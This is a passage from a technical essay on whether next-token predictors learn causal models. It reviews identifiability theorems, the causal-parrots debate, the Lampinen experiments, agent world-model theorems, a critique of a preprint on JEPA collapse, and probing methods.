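Like Z₁ and Z₂, A and B are independent and follow standard bell curves. We can calculate anything that depends on Z₁ and Z₂ from A and B, so a network that encodes A and B can match the distribution of the observations exactly. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that for any two or more independent factors, infinitely many encodings that thoroughly mix the factors fit the data equally well. A method without further assumptions is therefore not guaranteed to find the original factors.

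An intervention can distinguish the two encodings. Holding Z₁ at 2 changes only one coordinate of the original encoding, but in the mixed encoding it shifts the averages of both A and B to 1.41 and makes them always add up to 2.83. A learner that assumes each intervention acts on one cause can therefore reject A and B as the causes.

Several theorems establish how many interventions are enough to identify the causes. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 result that one perfect intervention on each cause is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, when the causes affect each other linearly and the observations are linear mixtures of them. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from everything that normally influences it. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) does not assume linearity. With two causes, data collected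 without intervening and one perfect intervention on each cause are enough, apart from some exceptional cases. With any number of causes, two different perfect interventions on each are enough. The learner does not have to know which variable an intervention changed.

Outside a laboratory, interventions on one variable at a time are rare. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) uses data from several environments in which many causes may change at once. If the environments differ in enough ways, a learner can recover each variable except for some mixing with its close neighbours in the causal graph. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, about log d environments are enough for d hidden variables, even if each intervention changes several unknown variables. As a rough explanation, ten environments allow 1,024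 patterns of which environments change a variable and which do not, enough to give each of 1,000 variables its own pattern.

All these results require some limit on what can change between environments. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that a model has to restrict which parts of the causal mechanisms, and of the process that turns causes into observations, can vary. Text probably breaks such restrictions. For example, medical journals and internet forums differ both in which illnesses they cover and in how they describe the same illness. The theorems also assume that the learner fits a particular kind of causal model, which a language model does not do. Even if two language models give identical output probabilities, their last layers are guaranteed to match only up to a linear map, which can mix all the coordinates.

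### Interventions reported in text

Suppose the owner of the barometer diary, who had never touched the needle, starts experimenting and writes entries such as "I pushed the needle down today. No storm." After enough such entries, a model that predicts the diary well has to give storms a probability of 0.31 after a sentence about pushing the needle and 0.8 after a sentence about a low reading. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the diary now records interventions as well as observations.

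*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes passive data from observational data. A model that only reads about an experiment learns passively, but the results it reads are still experimental. Scientific papers, accounts of cooking failures and records of programmers fixing bugs describe what people changed and what happened next.

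Reported interventions also make causal direction matter to the loss, though often only slightly. Take the case in which Y causes X, and suppose that one pair in every 1,000 carries a note that someone set X to 1. The correct probability that Y is 1 in such a pair is 0.5. A model that ignores the note predicts 0.8, so its loss on Y is:

−0.5 ln 0.8 − 0.5 ln 0.2 = 0.9163 nats

The lowest possible loss is 0.6931 nats, so the mistake adds 0.2231 nats on each annotated pair. Averaged over all pairs, it adds 0.0002 nats. As with other rare facts, a small improvement elsewhere could offset this increase.

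A perfect predictor of text learns what people would write about an experiment, which may differ from what would happen. Writers report some results and leave out others, and they repeat popular mistakes. If nearly every text claimed that a useless remedy cures colds, predicting that claim would lower the loss on those texts. Text can still provide evidence about interventions, but its reliability depends on how accurate and complete the reports are.

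### The case for causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues accept that text can contain causal knowledge, but argue that language models only repeat it. A scientist can learn that altitude lowers temperature by analysing measurements, while a language model can learn to repeat this fact from an encyclopedia. They call a model that only repeats such facts a "causal parrot".

Zečević and colleagues formalize this idea with two structural causal models. The first describes a part of the world, such as altitude and temperature. The second, which they call a meta model, describes a source of statements about that part of the world, so its variables are causal facts. A learner that only observes the statements can then answer questions about interventions on temperature or altitude. They regard the meta model as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem.

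"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimises the training error. Proving this would require finding the source of the facts in the training data and showing that the correct answers minimise that error. The paper considers both steps nearly impossible, so it tests how well models answer causal questions instead.

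The models were GPT-3, Luminous from the German company Aleph Alpha and OPT from Meta, with GPT-4 added later. One test had 36 questions about everyday physics, such as what happens when a ball rolls off a table. Another had 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. The last column shows the best results when the prompt also included worked examples:

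| Model | Everyday physics | Causal chains | Causal chains with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 19% | 20% | 80% |
| Luminous | 11% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-3 | 61% | 45% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 100% | – |

Part of the improvement from worked examples does not reflect better reasoning. In some setups, OPT and Luminous gave the same answer to every question, and always answering "yes" would score 75 percent on the chains. GPT-4's scores are also uncertain, because earlier versions of these questions were public before it was trained.

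Zečević and colleagues also asked the models which variables cause which in six systems with accepted causal graphs. The answers were unreliable and could change with the wording of the question. For a five-variable system related to cancer, GPT-4's graphs differed from the accepted one by about seven links on average.

These results show that the models of 2023 often failed, but they are weak evidence that the models' correct answers were recited. One small test counts against a strict reading of the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Because these things are invented, GPT-4 must have applied a general rule to the facts in the prompt. Zečević and colleagues could reply that the rule was in the training data, but a model that applies a learned rule to new causes does more than repeat causal facts.

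### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues directly tested whether passive training can produce causal skills that carry over to new systems. They reasoned that a model doesn't need to have seen a causal relation if it has learned how to discover one. For example, it could learn to imitate an expert who changes each variable in turn, observes the results, and uses them to reach a goal. The model can learn this strategy entirely from records, but it must be able to intervene after training to apply it.

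In their simplest experiment, a transformer learned only to predict the actions of an expert working with systems of five variables, A to E. Each system had new causal links. The expert first changed every variable once to see the effects, then chose the best intervention to maximise a given variable.

In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the transformer choose its own actions in systems where D had the strongest influence on E. It experimented, found the link from D to E and used it to raise E, achieving close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or following correlations.

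A second version had ten variables, but only five mattered at a time, and a cue identified which. The expert experimented only on those five. The transformer did the same for combinations of variables it had never seen together in training.

Another experiment used objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each round, only one of these features matters, and the player earns a reward by choosing the object that is unique in that feature. The player isn't told which feature matters, but can alter objects to find out before making a final choice. Lampinen and colleagues described this game in words to Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict text.

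The prompt contained four example rounds in which only two of the three features ever counted. Chinchilla then had to play a round in which the third feature counted. Its success rate was well above chance when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not without them. Lampinen and colleagues had selected the examples that worked best on rounds with the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt rather than what it would usually do.

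Explanations can even resolve ambiguities in the rest of the data. In a further test, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Some networks also had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. When a different object was later unique in each feature, these networks chose the one with the unique shape.

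An earlier paper by Willig and colleagues concluded that with language models "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess". The later experiments are good evidence against such a general claim. They do not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training records contained interventions and the models could make their own after training. When Lampinen and colleagues let a network only observe new systems, it could no longer infer their structure.

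The systems were small and had no causal loops, and the records were of an expert's almost perfect experiments. Ordinary text contains accounts that are far more confused and incomplete. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to learn more robust causal strategies than models trained only on records.

### What success under interventions requires

Another approach is to infer what a system must have learned from what it can do. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a sufficiently wide range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to increase a payoff, including a program that guesses labels.

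The two-variable example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing Y. We tell it that we have set X to 1, and that with probability r we will then set Y to 0. If X causes Y, the chance that Y ends up as 1 is:

0.8 × (1 − r)

This chance equals 0.5 when r = 0.375, so the best strategy is to guess 1 when r is lower and 0 when it is higher. If Y causes X, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − r), so the best guess is 0 for every r above zero. We can therefore tell which mechanism the agent's choices fit from the value of r at which its guess changes. That value also gives the probability, since 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. In the general proof, Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff.

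The theorem has strict conditions:

- The agent knows which intervention has taken place and chooses well after every possible mixture of local interventions, which change a variable without regard to the values of the others.
- Its decision affects the payoff but not the environment.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

Even then, the theorem excludes rare environments in which influences on the payoff happen to cancel out. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the recovered graph may lack some weak links.

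A low next-token loss does not meet these conditions, because it measures predictions on text from the same source as the training data. Richens and Everitt add that no training method can produce such an agent if the training data does not determine the causal model. Their theorem thus establishes what successful adaptation would prove about a model, but not that better prediction leads to adaptation.

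The theorem also concerns choices, not activations. A very large table listing the best decision after every intervention would contain the same information as a causal model, but no part of the table would have to correspond to a cause.

### What success across many goals requires

Richens and Everitt's agent faces new environments with the same payoff. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that must reach many different goals in one environment. They prove that one can infer from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

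Suppose a robot presses a button and a door sometimes opens. We give the robot a goal it can reach in two ways. It can commit to the door opening at most k times in n presses, or to it opening more than k times. A capable robot picks the likelier outcome. As we raise k, its choice switches near the typical number of openings, so we can infer the probability that the door opens from the value of k at the switch.

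If P is the true probability and δ is the agent's largest failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In this formula, n is the number of steps in the longest goal the agent can handle. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.37 with five steps, 0.11 with 50 and 0.03 with 500. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned their environment more precisely.

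The environment must have fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from each other. The original theorem also requires the agent to choose without randomness. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

They also prove that an agent that only has to achieve immediate results need not learn any such model. This result applies poorly to language models, even though they predict one token at a time. The theorem concerns an agent that reveals only which action it prefers, while a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

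An agent needs less causal knowledge to succeed across different goals than to succeed under interventions. If a state contains two variables that change together, the agent can plan perfectly with no information about which one influences the other. It only needs to predict how its own actions change the pair.

Two papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the test goals. If the agent's actions count as interventions, we can estimate what those actions do from its choices. We still cannot recover counterfactuals, because knowing how often each action succeeds does not tell us what a different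 action would have done on the same occasion.

Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of the state. Different hidden mechanisms can then look the same in every test, so we can no longer infer the mechanism from the agent's success. The agent's memory must still separate histories that call for clearly different bets, much as a perfect predictor must separate histories with different futures. Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

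### Testing causal reasoning

The scores in "Causal Parrots" come from models that are several generations old, and GPT-4 already did much better than GPT-3. Newer benchmarks have harder questions. *METER* (2026) contains 4,145 items, each with a text and questions at three levels. A model has to find causal relations in the text, predict the effect of a new event, and work out what would have happened if an earlier event had been different. In a medical example, it has to infer that a procedure to open a blocked artery would restore blood flow by clearing the blockage.

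The lowest level in *METER* differs from seeing in Pearl's hierarchy because the text already expresses the causal relations, so a model has to recognise them instead of inferring them from how often things occur together. A good score would show that a model can find and apply causal claims, as GPT-4 did with the invented words, but not that the model could discover a cause from measurements.

Other benchmarks test skills closer to those in Lampinen's experiments. *InterveneBench* (2026) covers reasoning about interventions and causal study design in real social systems. *ACED-Bench* (2026) evaluates how language-model agents acquire causal evidence and act on it. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) focuses on failures in counterfactual reasoning, which usually requires more than even perfect knowledge of interventions.

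Scores on such tests are hard to connect to pretraining loss because they also reflect later training. A model may also have memorized the answers to questions about familiar subjects. A more direct test would give reports of experiments on invented systems to base models with different losses. Researchers could then compare how well the models predict the results of interventions that the reports leave out.

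## Can a better predictor be a worse model of the system it predicts?

A model can improve its predictions by getting better at parts of the data its user does not care about. If its capacity is limited, it may even drop the parts the user does care about. Kejun Liu (2026) goes further in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, arguing that prediction systematically draws models away from the system they are meant to represent, and that scaling makes this worse. On this view, the scaling laws for language models "quantify precisely the wrong quantity".

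A simpler explanation for most of the preprint's evidence is that its error measure favours encoders whose output hardly varies, whether or not that output is predictable. Next-token loss does not have this flaw. The weaker point about limited capacity does apply to language models, and other researchers have better evidence for it.

### One number for a system and its environment

Liu divides what a model observes into a system s, which the user wants to model, and an environment e, which is everything else. Both change at each time step by fixed linear rules plus random noise. An encoder compresses them into a single number:

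y = w₁s + w₂e, with w₁² + w₂² = 1

Here, "unit length" refers to the condition on the weights. The system encoder has weights (1, 0) and returns s, and the environment encoder has weights (0, 1) and returns e.

A predictor multiplies the current y by a constant to guess the next y. This is latent self-prediction, in which an encoder's present output has to predict its own future output. With the best constant, the average squared error is:

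error = V − C²/V = V × (1 − r²)

V is the variance of the encoder's output y, C is the covariance between consecutive values of y, and r = C/V is their correlation. An encoder can have a low error either because each output is easy to predict from the previous one (r² is close to 1) or because its output barely varies (V is small).

Liu's theorem states that, for some stable systems, every unit-length encoder with the lowest error differs from the system encoder and puts more weight on e than on s. A corollary is that allowing more complex encoders cannot make the system encoder the best one, because adding options can only lower the minimum error.

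The preprint's main measure is causal fidelity, the share of an encoder's total sensitivity that is to the system. It is the change in y caused by a small change in s, divided by the sum of the changes caused by s and by e. The system encoder has a fidelity of 1, and the environment encoder has a fidelity of 0.

### The worked example

The proof rests on one example:

next s = 0.05s − 0.90e + noise with variance 0.05

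next e = 0.98e + noise with variance 0.10

In matrix form, A = [[0.05, −0.90], [0, 0.98]]. The environment drifts slowly, since each value keeps 98 percent of the last one. The system keeps only 5 percent of its own last value and follows the environment with the sign reversed.

After running for a long time, the variances settle. The variance of e must equal 0.98² times itself plus 0.10, which gives 0.10/(1 − 0.9604) = 2.525. The same reasoning gives a variance of 2.312 for s and a covariance of −2.342 between the two. For the system encoder, the covariance between successive outputs is:

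C = 0.05 × 2.312 + 0.90 × 2.342 = 2.223

error = 2.312 − 2.223²/2.312 ≈ 0.174

For the environment encoder, r is 0.98, so the error is 2.525 × (1 − 0.98²) = 0.100. The best encoder lies 43.7 degrees from the system axis, with weights of 0.723 on s and 0.691 on e, and its error is 0.074. The system encoder's error is 2.35 times as large, and Liu concludes that prediction favours an encoder that is not faithful to the system.

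### A low error from an output that hardly varies

Dividing each error by the variance of the encoder's own output changes the picture. The last row below adds the encoder whose output is the most predictable by this standard:

| Encoder | Causal fidelity | Error | Variance of output | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, s | 1 | 0.174 | 2.312 | 92% |
| Environment, e | 0 | 0.100 | 2.525 | 96% |
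| Lowest error, 0.723s + 0.691e | 0.51 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |
| Most predictable, 0.879e − 0.477s | 0.35 | 0.117 | 4.441 | 97% |

The encoder with the lowest error predicts almost nothing about its own future. Its output is nearly random, but the randomness is small. We can see why by substituting the rules for s and e into its formula:

next y = 0.036s + 0.026e + new noise

The system follows the environment with the sign reversed, so adding the two in nearly equal amounts cancels what they share. More than 99 percent of the output's variance is then noise from the latest step. According to the preprint's supplement, the direction of lowest error almost coincides with the direction of lowest variance. We would expect this if the error were low only because the variance is low, though Liu reads it as a sign that prediction and compression favour the same encoder.

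The result also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose we record s in units ten times larger, such as centimetres instead of millimetres, so that its values become ten times smaller. The system is unchanged, but the system encoder's error falls from 0.174 to 0.0017, far below the environment encoder's 0.100, and the optimum moves to about 5 degrees from the system axis. A conclusion about what prediction favours should not reverse because of a change in units.

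The example does not quite support the theorem either. At 43.7 degrees, the best encoder puts slightly more weight on s than on e, but the theorem requires more weight on e. The proof can be repaired with an example in which the two variables do not affect each other and the environment has less noise, because the environment encoder then has the lowest error. So the theorem is true, but the error it refers to depends on units.

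After the correction for variance, the environment is still somewhat easier to predict than the system, and the most predictable encoder gives it more weight. But in this example the environment, e, drives the system, s. Raising e by one unit lowers the next value of s by 0.90, while raising s by one unit changes its next value by only 0.05. The environment therefore predicts the system's next value better than the system's own current value does, with an error of 0.050 compared with 0.174 in the supplement. An encoder that returns e tracks a real cause of the system's behaviour, yet its causal fidelity is zero, because the measure shows how much an encoder depends on the variable that the user named, regardless of what causes what.

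### The sweep of 2,695 networks

Liu also trained small neural networks as encoders, each with 64 hidden units that mapped s and e to one number. Liu ran them on 539 settings of the dynamics with five random starts each, for a total of 2,695 runs. Causal fidelity averaged 0.49 and exceeded 0.70 in only 2.5 percent of runs. Prediction error was on average 99.3 percent lower than the best linear encoder's, so Liu infers that more powerful encoders predict much better without becoming more faithful.

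The linear encoders had weights of unit length, but the preprint describes no such limit on the networks' outputs. Halving a network's output divides its squared error by four, so shrinking the output to a twelfth of its size would be enough to lower the error by 99.3 percent. A network that always returns the same number has no error. The improvement may therefore reflect collapse, in which an encoder's outputs become nearly the same for every input. This is an inference, since the preprint does not report the variance of the outputs.

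The average fidelity of 0.49 fits the same explanation. Random starting weights treat the two inputs alike, so untrained networks should average about 0.5. Comparing the trained networks with untrained ones would show how much of the result came from training.

The description of the sweep also conflicts with its results. Liu reports keeping only settings where the coupling between e and s was smaller than one minus the larger of the two persistence values (0.05 and 0.98 in the worked example). The highest-fidelity setting has a coupling of −0.95 and an environment persistence of 0.95, which breaks this rule.

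### More environment variables

In another test, one system variable depended on 10, 50 or 100 environment variables. Liu reports that the best linear encoder captured almost nothing about the system, with a fidelity of about 10⁻⁸. Its error was lower than the system encoder's by 0.60 with 10 variables, 0.85 with 50, and 1.17 with 100, which is a 92 percent reduction. The preprint presents this trend as evidence that the gap grows with scale.

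The figures imply that the best encoder's error was about 0.10, the noise variance of a single environment variable, in all three cases. The gap grew only because the system encoder's error increased.

Even that growth contradicts the setup. Liu divides a fixed amount of coupling among the environment variables, so by the preprint's formulas the variance of s stays below 0.5 in every listed setting. An encoder's error cannot exceed the variance of its output, so no encoder could beat the system encoder by 0.60, let alone 1.17. At the weakest coupling, the system encoder should have an error of about 0.05, while any encoder that ignores the system has an error of at least 0.10. Either the experiment differed from its description or the figures are wrong.

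### The recurrent networks

The third experiment is closer to ordinary prediction. The system was a Duffing oscillator, a kind of spring that gets stiffer the further it is stretched, and a randomly drifting environment pushed it. Liu trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry a memory forward as LSTMs do. Some had to predict the next values of both the system and the environment, while others had to predict only the system, which the preprint calls operational grounding. Both groups predicted the variables themselves, so a network could not lower its error by shrinking them.

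A network counted as environment-dominant if the strongest correlation between any of its memory units and e exceeded the strongest correlation with s. Of the 51 networks trained on both variables, 28 were environment-dominant, compared with 12 of the 49 trained on the system alone. But the two correlations were nearly equal in almost every network. When the correlation with e had to be at least 5 percent stronger, the counts fell to 1 of 51 and 0 of 49. The signal is weak, according to the supplement. Most of the networks seem to have represented both variables about equally well.

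Liu puts more trust in a test with a changed environment, in which e returned to its average three times as fast and its noise was twice as large. The error of the networks trained on both variables rose by a factor of 1.82, while the error of the others stayed the same. This difference has an explanation that does not involve representations. The noise in s had a standard deviation of 0.3 per unit of time, and the noise in e went from 0.2 to 0.4. No model can predict this noise, so even a perfect predictor of both variables would see its squared error rise by a factor of:

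(0.3² + 0.4²) / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.25/0.13 = 1.92

A perfect predictor of the system alone would score the same, because the noise in s did not change. If Liu scored each network on everything it was trained to predict, as the setup suggests, the test mainly measured how noisy the targets were.

### How encoders collapse

There seems to be no published reply to the preprint, but researchers who work on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) know the flaw in its error measure well. Yann LeCun proposed this design in 2022 as a way to learn from video and other data without predicting every pixel. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent representation, and a predictor uses the current list to forecast the next one. Training adjusts the encoder that produces both the predictor's input and its target, so it can make the task easier by changing the target.

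As De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, point out, a collapsed encoder also minimises the prediction error. Many JEPAs avoid this outcome through the way they are trained. They take the target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and treat it as fixed when they adjust the encoder itself. A version with one weight shows when this works. Let the encoder multiply its input by w, the slow copy multiply it by a nearly equal weight, and the predictor multiply the encoder's output by p. For an input with variance 1, each training step changes w in proportion to:

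−p²w + pw = p(1 − p)w

The first part shrinks the output and the second pulls it towards the target. If p is between 0 and 1, a small w grows and the encoder starts to learn, but if p is above 1, w shrinks towards zero. De Melo Costa and colleagues derived a general form of this condition for linear encoders and found the predicted boundary between learning and collapse in more than 800 configurations trained on tabular data.

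Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, show what collapse does to a representation. They trained encoders on a version of the video game Pong, with a fast ball, two bats and a slowly changing score, and then used probes to read these features from the encoders' outputs. An error of 1 means that the probe did about as well as always guessing the average:

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
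|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Trained on prediction alone | 1.260 | 1.001 | 0.930 |
| Prediction plus a penalty against collapse, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| The same, after a search for better settings | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Training on prediction alone destroyed information that a random network had kept. Liu also trained encoders to predict their own future outputs and describes no protection against collapse, so collapse is a plausible explanation for the results of Liu's sweep.

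Training loss can fall even when a model's representation has collapsed, so *UWM-JEPA* (2026) does not treat it as "a collapse metric". The paper instead checks whether probes can recover known quantities on held-out data, and how many independent directions the representation uses.

### What latent prediction recovers when the variance is fixed

Fixing the variance of each output is one way to prevent collapse. Minimising the distance between successive outputs is then equivalent to maximising their correlation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses this to prove a result that contrasts with Liu's. It assumes a world of independent, normally distributed variables, all with the same correlation ρ from one step to the next. The encoder must have one output per variable, and its outputs must also be independent and normally distributed. The encoder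 with the lowest error then recovers the true variables, up to a rotation.

The proof depends on how quickly different functions of a variable lose their correlation over time. The correlation is ρ for a linear function, but only ρ² for the quadratic part of a function and ρ³ for the cubic part. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the output harder to predict. The prediction error also limits how far an encoder's representation can be from a rotation of the true variables, so the two are close when the error is near its minimum and the variances are nearly right. In such a world, better prediction does bring a model closer to the variables behind its data.

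Liu's example falls outside these assumptions, because one variable drives the other and the encoder has a single output. Even this favourable result does not separate the causes, since a rotation can mix every cause with every other. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, agree that accurate prediction does not in general recover the separate causes. They prove that a JEPA can recover them if its data include actions that change the system's mechanisms in enough different ways, and if its training also discourages the loss of information. For d variables, their condition requires 2d + 1 suitably different actions. As with the theorems on interventions, the information that separates the causes comes from variation in the data.

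### Predictable distractors

An encoder can avoid collapse and still represent the wrong things. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) uses short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. In some videos the background changed every frame, and in others it stayed fixed within a video but differed between videos.

When the background is fixed, an encoder can copy some of the background noise and ignore the dot. The copied values stay the same from frame to frame, so the prediction error is zero, and they vary between videos, which satisfies the usual penalties against collapse. In the experiments, JEPAs failed to track the dot when the background was fixed but located it well when the background kept changing. Models trained to reconstruct the images could locate the dot with either kind of background, except when the noise was very bright.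 The paper suggests that a JEPA trained on dashboard videos might encode slow clouds and neglect the behaviour of other drivers.

The default JEPA in the Pong experiment failed in a similar way because its representation kept the score but lost the ball's position. The representation had 192 dimensions, more than enough for the six variables that describe the game's positions and score. A search for better settings recovered most of the ball's position in Pong, but the same method still lost several objects in a golf game.

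Unpredictable features can also disappear from a representation. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) used small images in which a patch in one corner was randomly on or off at each step and determined which action would earn a reward. The rest of the image changed predictably. A probe recovered the patch's state from a JEPA's representation with 51 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The representation still varied in about 40 directions, so it had not collapsed. Increasing its size from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised the accuracy only to 56 percent. An encoder trained to reconstruct the image kept the patch perfectly, and so did a JEPA that also learned from rewards. Labelling just 2 percent of the steps with their rewards raised the probe's accuracy to 77 percent.

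Pendharkar's result is the clearest support for the concern behind Liu's preprint. The objective made the representation worse for the user's purpose, and extra capacity barely helped. But Pendharkar's patch didn't affect anything else in the image, whereas Liu's environment drives the system.

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) proves that an ideally trained JEPA with limited capacity keeps the set of features whose present values carry the most information about the same set's future values. Whether a feature belongs in the set therefore depends on the other features in it. A traffic light that changes at random is impossible to predict, but its present colour helps predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop, so the light can be worth keeping if the set includes the cyclist.

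The researchers tested this with a simulated light and two pictures. At each step, one picture stayed and the other was replaced. The light always changed at random, but they varied how often its colour determined which picture would be replaced. The more often it did, the better a probe could read the light from the representation. In another experiment, the representation had limited room for two pairs of pictures. Making one pair more predictable weakened the representation of the other, even though the second pair had not changed. Such selection can therefore preserve causes when they help predict something else in the set, but it can also drop a feature for reasons unrelated to it.

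### Why next-token loss is different

Collapsing to the same output for every context raises a language model's next-token loss, because the targets are the tokens of the text, which training cannot change. A collapsed model could do no better than predict each token's overall frequency. If it shrank all its scores towards zero, it would give every token the same probability. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, its loss would be ln 128,000 = 11.8 nats, several times that of a trained model.

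Fixed targets also change the result of Liu's example. Suppose each encoder's output has to predict the next values of both s and e, and add up the two squared errors:

| What the predictor receives | Error on its own next output | Error on the next s and e |
|---|---|---|
| s and e | – | 0.150 |
| Only e | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| Only s | 0.174 | 0.421 |
| 0.723s + 0.691e | 0.074 | 4.78 |
| A constant | 0 | 4.84 |

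The encoder that was best at predicting itself now predicts barely better than a constant. The environment encoder predicts nearly as well as one that sees both variables, because the environment largely determines what happens next. Here, the encoder that predicts best also follows the main cause.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) examines what happens when a model trained on text predicts latent representations instead of tokens. A predictor trained on squared error minimizes its error by predicting the average of all plausible targets. Several words could complete "I really like", and the average of their representations need not correspond to any of them. The encoder can reduce the error by making the representations of those words more alike, which discards the differences between them. Next-token training does not reward this, because the model can give each word its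 own probability.

Dinh and Vo trained one JEPA on 100,000 English sentences and another on 100,000 images. The text model's representations became increasingly similar to each other and were of little use for other tasks, while the image model's stayed varied. The same pattern appeared in five samples of text. The runs were short and used a training schedule chosen to make this collapse easy to observe, so they do not show that every version would fail. Dinh and Vo note that two recent systems use latent prediction on text, but only alongside an ordinary language-modelling loss.

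The other difference is the size of the representation. Under Liu's corollary, more capacity does not help, but "capacity" there means the complexity of an encoder that still returns one number. An encoder with two outputs could return both s and e. Language models have hundreds or thousands of activations in each layer, so a large model can often represent one useful variable without losing another.

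### Where limited capacity goes

Text contains far more information than any model can store, so language models still have to leave some out. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studied what models leave out by adding invented biographies to ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The researchers trained Pythia models on the mixture and tested how many of these facts the models could complete.

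A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts in biographies when these made up 25 percent or less of its training text. Above 30 percent, its accuracy began to climb. Longer training barely helped below the threshold, and at 20 percent accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with four times as many biographies, learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 percent of the text, but 80 percent of the facts when they made up 40 percent.

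Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most for their weight. An item's weight is the capacity it uses, and its worth is how much it lowers the average loss. If capacity used for web text lowers the loss more than capacity used for biographies, the model with the lowest loss stores no biographies. Someone who needed those facts would be better served by a model that had learned them, even if its loss on the mixture were higher.

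In this case, scaling helps. Improvements on web text get smaller as a model grows. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, an extra parameter lowers the loss about one-eleventh as much at 410 million parameters as at 70 million. Facts that were not worth storing in the small model can therefore become worth storing in the larger one. Gu and colleagues found this pattern when they varied only model size. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size, then rose rapidly to more than 60 percent, and rarer biographies required larger models.

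Changing the data can also help. One remedy was to train on a random subset of the biographies while keeping the total share of biographical text the same. Each remaining biography then appeared often enough for the models to learn it, and they memorised more people in total than when trained on all the biographies.

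## What do models learn in worlds whose rules are known?

Because the process behind human text is unknown, some researchers train the same kinds of network on board games, street maps and planetary orbits. The networks still learn to predict the next token, but each token is a move, a turn or a position. The researchers know all the states and rules behind these tokens, so they can look for a world model, meaning the network's internal model of those states and rules, and check its accuracy.

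Most networks in these experiments predicted almost perfectly. Some represented the right states, and others relied on shortcuts. In the taxi experiment, two research groups drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same network.

### How to test for a world model

The simplest test is whether a network's top prediction is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show that a program can score well on this test without any information about the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random almost always makes a legal move, because more than 99 percent of possible positions have no full column. The paper also proves that a model has recovered the whole system if it identifies exactly the legal next tokens after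 every legal sequence, but this guarantee, like the one for zero excess loss, requires a perfect score.

A probe can test whether a network's activations contain the current state. But a probe may be accurate because it learned the task itself, so researchers also run it on an untrained network. Another check is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They give the inputs random labels, train the probe to predict those, and calculate:

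selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else. Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe for parts of speech scored 94 percent on the real labels and 74 percent when each word had a random label. The difference, its selectivity, was only 20 points, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels. If the activations identify the word, a probe can use them to look up any label attached to it.

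Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes by editing the activations until the probe decodes a different state, then checking whether the output fits the new state. Even if it does, the network may have other ways to produce the same output.

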